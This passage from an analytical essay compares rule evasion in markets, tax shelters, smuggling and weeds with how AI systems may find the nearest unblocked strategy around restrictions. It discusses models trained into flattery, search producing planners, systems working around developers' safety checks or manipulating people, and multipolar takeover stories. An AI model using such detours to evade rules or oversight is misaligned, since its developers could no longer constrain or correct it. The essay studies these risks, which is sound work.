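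The records can also understate intent. The subcommittee's staff found that KPMG restricted what its employees put in their files, and careful evaders may leave nothing that reveals their purpose. Interviews with former traffickers miss many successful smugglers, who are still working and will not talk. Those who do talk may describe a lucky choice as a plan to make a better story, or say they were following orders to reduce their own responsibility. So these sources can establish that deliberate evasion happens, and sometimes how it works, but not how much of a market's evasion is deliberate.

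### Laws that ask about purpose

Some laws against evasion depend on why people acted. The best-known American example is the economic substance doctrine, which courts developed over several decades and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on his federal income tax, and he must have a substantial purpose for it other than reducing that tax. The authorities therefore don't have to describe every possible shelter in advance, because a promoter who changes the details of a banned scheme still hasn't given it another purpose.

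Asking about purpose would have been useful in Lehman's case. The test in the accounting standard was whether the bank had given up control of its securities, and Lehman could adjust the collateral until it could argue that it had. Valukas concluded that Repo 105 had no business purpose except to improve the balance sheet, but this did not settle whether Lehman had complied with the standard. The claims he thought a court could uphold concerned Lehman's failure to tell investors what it was doing.

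People can also manufacture evidence of purpose. BLIPS was more likely to survive a challenge if clients had expected to make money from the investment. KPMG therefore treated the test of purpose as one more condition for the product to meet. It drafted a statement for its opinion letter in which the client said he had independently reviewed the transaction and believed there was a reasonable opportunity for a reasonable profit before tax. KPMG knew the chance of a profit was remote, and it sometimes refused to let clients change the statements it had written for them.

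Such laws are harder to apply to a practice that spreads without being understood. For example, a tax rule might treat any equipment lease of five years or more as a purchase, so that businesses cannot deduct the rent. One leasing company happens to use a 59-month contract, for a reason nobody remembers. Bakeries that sign it pay less tax and have more money to open branches, and new bakeries copy the paperwork of the ones that are growing. Eventually most bakery leases last 59 months. Each baker signs to get an oven, so he has a substantial purpose other than tax, and the lease changes his economic position. The economic substance doctrine would not deny him the deduction, although the government has lost the revenue that the five-year limit was supposed to protect.

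The doctrine can still apply to some people who do not understand what they are doing. A BLIPS client might sincerely have believed the sales pitch, but his transaction would still fail if it had no meaningful effect apart from tax. The bakers escape because their leases have a real use. To recover the revenue, the government would have to change the rule, for example by treating long and short leases alike, but it would not need to find out what anyone was thinking.

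Export controls carry criminal penalties for people who break the rules wilfully, but the government can also impose civil fines on exporters who did not know they were breaking them. These fines give exporters a reason to find out where their chips are going. A law that depends entirely on purpose may instead give tax shelter promoters a reason to keep their clients ignorant. If courts disallow a shelter whenever the client admits that he bought it to avoid tax, the shelters that last will tend to be the ones whose clients sincerely believe they have made an investment.

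## What the market case shows about AI systems

Courts can ask what a tax adviser was trying to do because he was trying to do something. Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy should hold even where that question has no answer, since it covers any search that may happen upon an option similar to the forbidden one. Markets look like good evidence for it, and someone who wanted to argue from them to AI systems could reason as follows:

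1. When a rule blocks a profitable practice, a market often settles on a close substitute that the rule does not cover.
2. A market has no planner and is not itself an agent.
3. So something that is not an agent can find the nearest unblocked strategy.
4. So a search through many options is enough to find it, given a criterion that favours the result the rule's makers wanted to prevent.
5. Training an AI system is such a search, and its designers cannot list every option they would want to forbid.
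6. So training can find the nearest unblocked strategy even if no agent takes part in the search.

The two premises about markets are true in many cases, though few of the people who stopped trying to cross from Libya took the western route instead, and the Cali organisation came close to being a planner. The doubtful step is from 3 to 4. A market consists of people, and substitutes may emerge only because those people look for them.

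On the aggregated-intention account, the market case shows that a system can evade a rule without a planner, but it does not show that a system can do so without agents. Evasion without a planner still matters for AI systems that contain several agents. Suppose a company runs fifty software agents, each with its own task, and blocks a website that they all use. If several of them separately find copies of the site elsewhere, the block has failed even though no agent planned for the others.

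The step is much safer on the selection-based account. If the cocaine would have ended up on the river even with no smuggler trying to avoid the air force, then evasion doesn't require anyone to intend it. The smugglers would still have used their minds to notice a prosperous neighbour and copy him. Extending the conclusion to a search with no minds in it therefore requires a further premise, that something mindless can supply a variety of practices, preserve them and spread the ones that work. The program that evolved tax schemes did this, though people supplied its parts and its scoring formula.

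Selection plausibly explains some smuggling routes, but it is a poor explanation of BLIPS or Repo 105. The inference from markets to AI systems is therefore stronger for simple detours than for contrived ones. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI takes a simple detour when it switches from heroin to cocaine. Its plan to pay people to administer the drug is closer to a tax shelter, and markets provide little evidence that a search without understanding would find such a plan.

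### Weeds and tax lawyers

Even if the argument from markets fails, a search and a criterion may still be enough to produce evasion. Weeds support this conclusion more directly than markets do, so they are a better place to start the argument. A resistant blackgrass plant may be only one mutation away from the plants the farmer is killing. The criterion is survival and reproduction, and weeds have no intentions that could explain the result.

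Weeds also show how limited such a search can be. Suppose one plant in a million is resistant, and each year's spraying kills 99 percent of the others. The ratio of resistant to ordinary plants then rises a hundredfold every year, and after three years they are equally common. But if the field has only 100,000 plants, there is about a 90 percent chance that none is resistant at the start, and in that case the farmer may clear the field.

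Markets also include people who understand the rule. KPMG's specialists could reject an idea before any client lost money on it. British taxpayers brought their income forward before the 50 percent rate took effect, whereas weeds cannot respond to a herbicide before anyone sprays it. People can also combine steps that would be useless separately, such as the loan premium and the partnership in BLIPS. In a population that changes by small mutations, each change usually has to be useful, or at least harmless, on its own.

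Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests how the two kinds of search fit together. Many systems have an outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, that measures what matters, but learning from it takes many trials. The outer test trains and constrains a faster inner process, which learns from fewer trials but may optimize for the wrong thing. A smuggler who studies the patrols is using an inner process, and losing his business would be the outer test. Markets are therefore good evidence of how much faster evasion becomes when the participants can think, but poor evidence that evasion needs no thought.

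### A search that produces a planner

An AI system may involve both kinds of search, one while its developers train it and another when it acts. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A control process has one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course, but it can fly only one path, so every correction counts. Some controllers, such as thermostats, don't think ahead. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated results without any apparent representation of a target.

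Training a neural network selects among settings of its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Suppose people rate a model's answers out of ten, and its designers subtract five points from any answer that calls the user brilliant. One setting produces answers that call the user brilliant, which people rate at nine, so it scores four. Another calls the question unusually thoughtful and scores eight, and a third gives plain answers and scores six. Training will favour the setting that praises the question, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. The model need not represent the penalty at all, and the training procedure only adjusts numbers to raise a score.

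AI training resembles the spread of resistant weeds, but not exactly. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, points out in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, while even bad parameter settings provide information about which way to adjust them. Training also doesn't select among whole systems that have to survive. These differences matter for whether AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They don't protect designers from ending up with the flattering model, because a procedure that learns from its failures should find a nearby substitute faster than random mutation would.

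A trained model that acts in the world is a controller, because it cannot undo actions such as sending an email. It may also search before it acts, as a chess program examines many moves before making one. Demski says that the best way known to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, and that effective controllers very often come from a search themselves. A process without a mind can therefore produce a planner. Evolution produced tax lawyers, who look for gaps in rules, and training may produce a model that does the same.

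Whether the process that made a system is mindless is a separate question from whether the system itself is. A thinking process can also produce a mindless system, as when an engineer thinks hard about the temperature of a house to build a thermostat that does not think at all. In *The Road to Wanting*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the distinction with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that its engineers wanted fame and promotion, among other things, while the machine searched through chess moves. It would be a mistake to think that the engineers searched through the moves or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous.

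| System | What finds the detour | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training | Small adjustments that raise its score | Weeds under a herbicide |
| A trained model that repeats fixed habits | Nothing new, since training has already found it | Bakers who sign the 59-month lease |
| A trained model that plans | Its own search through possible actions | A tax lawyer |
| Many planning models with different owners | Each model's search, and competition among them | The cocaine trade |

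It can be hard to tell which row a system belongs in. If a model gets around a restriction the first time it meets it, training under that restriction cannot have selected that workaround, but training may have selected a general habit of trying something different after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar uncertainty about digger wasps. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. She may have learned from experience or only had slightly less rigid reflexes.

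Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a model's motives. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* compares several predictions about what powerful AIs will be like. The AIs might pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a mixture of context-specific habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three would produce behaviour that training favours. Similarly, competition made the directors of the banks that survived a cap on interest rates act alike, whatever they thought of the cap. Their motives would matter again once the competition eased, and a model's motives may matter once it leaves training.

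Demski does not regard his distinction between selection and control as settled. He considers defining selection as a process where only the end result matters, but natural selection is a counterexample, since every organism actually lives or dies. Smuggling is another, since each failed trial is a lost cargo. Demski also suggests that the two may be ways of analysing a system rather than types of system. For evasion, it still helps to ask who or what tried the alternatives, and whether the trials took place in the world or in someone's plans.

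### Learning what a rule is for

The obvious remedy for the flattering model is to teach a system what the forbidden cases have in common. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the philosopher and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch against breaking white vases, but the robot then breaks a blue one, so they add another. A robot that could work out the purpose of these patches would stop breaking vases altogether. Armstrong asks whether a more varied list of patches could teach much more. From rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying a drunk person's orders, a system might infer that it should not imprison small children. He leaves this open, and worries that the system might learn to manipulate people instead. He appears to have said in a later comment that he no longer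 really agrees with the post.

Another comment describes a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, it found a strategy close to its old one. If anyone could have written a patch that expressed the purpose of the new rules, it might have prevented this.

Readers of the post also disagree about whether training would teach a system the right general rule. One argues that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the reward comes from the button, and a system that acts on this explanation will try to get the button pressed.

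Tax shelters show that understanding a rule does not prevent evasion. KPMG's specialists knew what the tax code was for, and this knowledge helped them find what it failed to cover. Teaching an AI system the purpose of a rule helps only if that purpose becomes part of the criterion by which the system ranks its options. The ban then covers more cases, and the nearest unblocked option is further from the original. Such an option may still exist, because a learned notion of a vase has borderline cases, and a search can find an object just outside them. If the purpose does not enter the criterion, the system has only gained knowledge it can use to evade the rule. This risk is absent with weeds and small for a model that only repeats fixed habits, but it is serious for one that plans.

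### Replacing the participants

Even if designers could teach one system the point of a rule, others might keep evading it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) is concerned with outcomes that do not depend on any particular system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing the destination.

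Critch's test is to change who carries out which steps and see whether the result stays the same. In one story, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they automate the engineers first. In the first story, the automated companies abandon banks for digital currencies, while in a third some banks automate to keep up. Each time, companies that automate less fall behind, and the others trade increasingly among themselves until they use up resources that people need to live. Critch regards competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production, whoever does the producing. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who commented on the concept, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular agents do.

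The cocaine trade passes this test, since newcomers took over when police arrested the Cali leaders. But the test does not show that the trade is intention-independent. The group still goes to the restaurant if one hungry walker goes home and another hungry person joins, but it probably would not go if all the walkers were replaced by people who had just eaten. Testing whether the participants' aims matter requires replacing them with participants who lack those aims, as Gode and Sunder did when they replaced business students with random traders. The restaurant is also a slightly misleading example for markets, because the walkers share a destination, while rival companies need not share a goal.

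Since Critch invented the stories, their common ending is not evidence about the real economy. Competition doesn't fully explain that ending. A company whose software faithfully served its owners could automate as quickly as its rivals, and the owners would presumably object if they were going to lose their drinking water. Critch assumes that training gives the software its true objectives and that these are opaque. He could add that each owner may gain from something that harms them all, like the traffickers who each send one load too many.

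Giving AI systems better preferences is the natural response if the danger lies in particular systems. But if it lies in competitive pressure, correcting one company's system may achieve as little as arresting one group of traffickers, and governments would have to reduce the pressure or change how companies interact. Critch thinks both responses are valuable. He declines to call the process itself an agent because he expects that would confuse more than it would help.

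### Whether danger requires desire

Nobody in Critch's stories wants people to die out. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about a single powerful AI. In their supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds that such an AI need not resent anyone, and that human extinction would be a side effect of its steering towards something that seems pointless to people.

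*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that the demand for capable systems is likely to produce this sort of wanting, because a very hard task, such as curing ageing, probably requires a system that persists through setbacks. On this argument, companies that train AIs to solve such problems will make them more driven. A comparison elsewhere in the supplement shows why this might extend to unfamiliar obstacles. A driver who has learned the street map, rather than memorised a list of turns, can plan another route when police close a street.

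In an earlier post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A commenter objects that Soares uses "want" in two senses, first counting any system that completes a long task as wanting to complete it, and then assuming that a system with wants will undermine its developers' tests and safety measures.

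This objection shows a real gap in the argument. Under Soares's definition, the cocaine trade arguably wants to deliver cocaine, because it does so despite air forces, navies and arrests. But it would not resist a fall in demand. A system can work around some obstacles and not others, so we need further evidence that an AI will treat its developers' checks as obstacles. The street map argument makes this more likely but doesn't prove it.

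In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to the book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says that computers have no wants and only follow instructions, and that behaviour which looks goal-directed results from training and is not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much. His view is a useful warning against assuming that a system has other human motives because it pursues one target. But if a program reliably finds ways round a restriction, the restriction has failed whether or not the program is an agent, and that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends only on the behaviour.

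The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a more detailed criticism in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to self-preservation, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programs. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but the deception helps its genes spread. A language model gains nothing comparable when it misleads a user, since whether it is propagated does not depend on the lie. In his view, the model only appears to deceive.

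Boudry is right that intelligence does not imply a drive for self-preservation, and that selection for useful answers differs from selection for survival. But circumventing a rule doesn't require having anything to gain or lose. Training favours a model that flatters users, even though the model gets nothing from flattering them. The 59-month lease likewise spreads even though a lease has no interests.

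He also accepts that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. His dispute with the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels is therefore narrower than it first appears. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) notes that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want people to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their earlier paper, *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The STEALTH experiments were a breeder scenario, while the smuggling trade is closer to an ecosystem, because the authorities can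 remove smugglers but cannot decide what makes smuggling profitable.

Drexler also accepts that systems can do harm without desires, but he worries about a different harm. Companies select AI systems for pleasing people, much as breeders selected dogs, and he fears systems that give people what they appear to want while weakening their judgment. His present-day example is social media algorithms that maximise engagement and produce addiction and polarisation. He does not deny that AI systems can pursue goals, but he argues that survival drives do not arise by default. He also argues that some designs that are both highly capable and easy to steer would be enough to show that this danger is avoidable.

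That is enough to answer the claim that every capable AI must become dangerous, but it does not show that companies will choose the safer designs. If systems that act on their own for longer earn more money, the companies that sell them will grow and others will copy them, even if no company wants AI as a whole to become harder to control.
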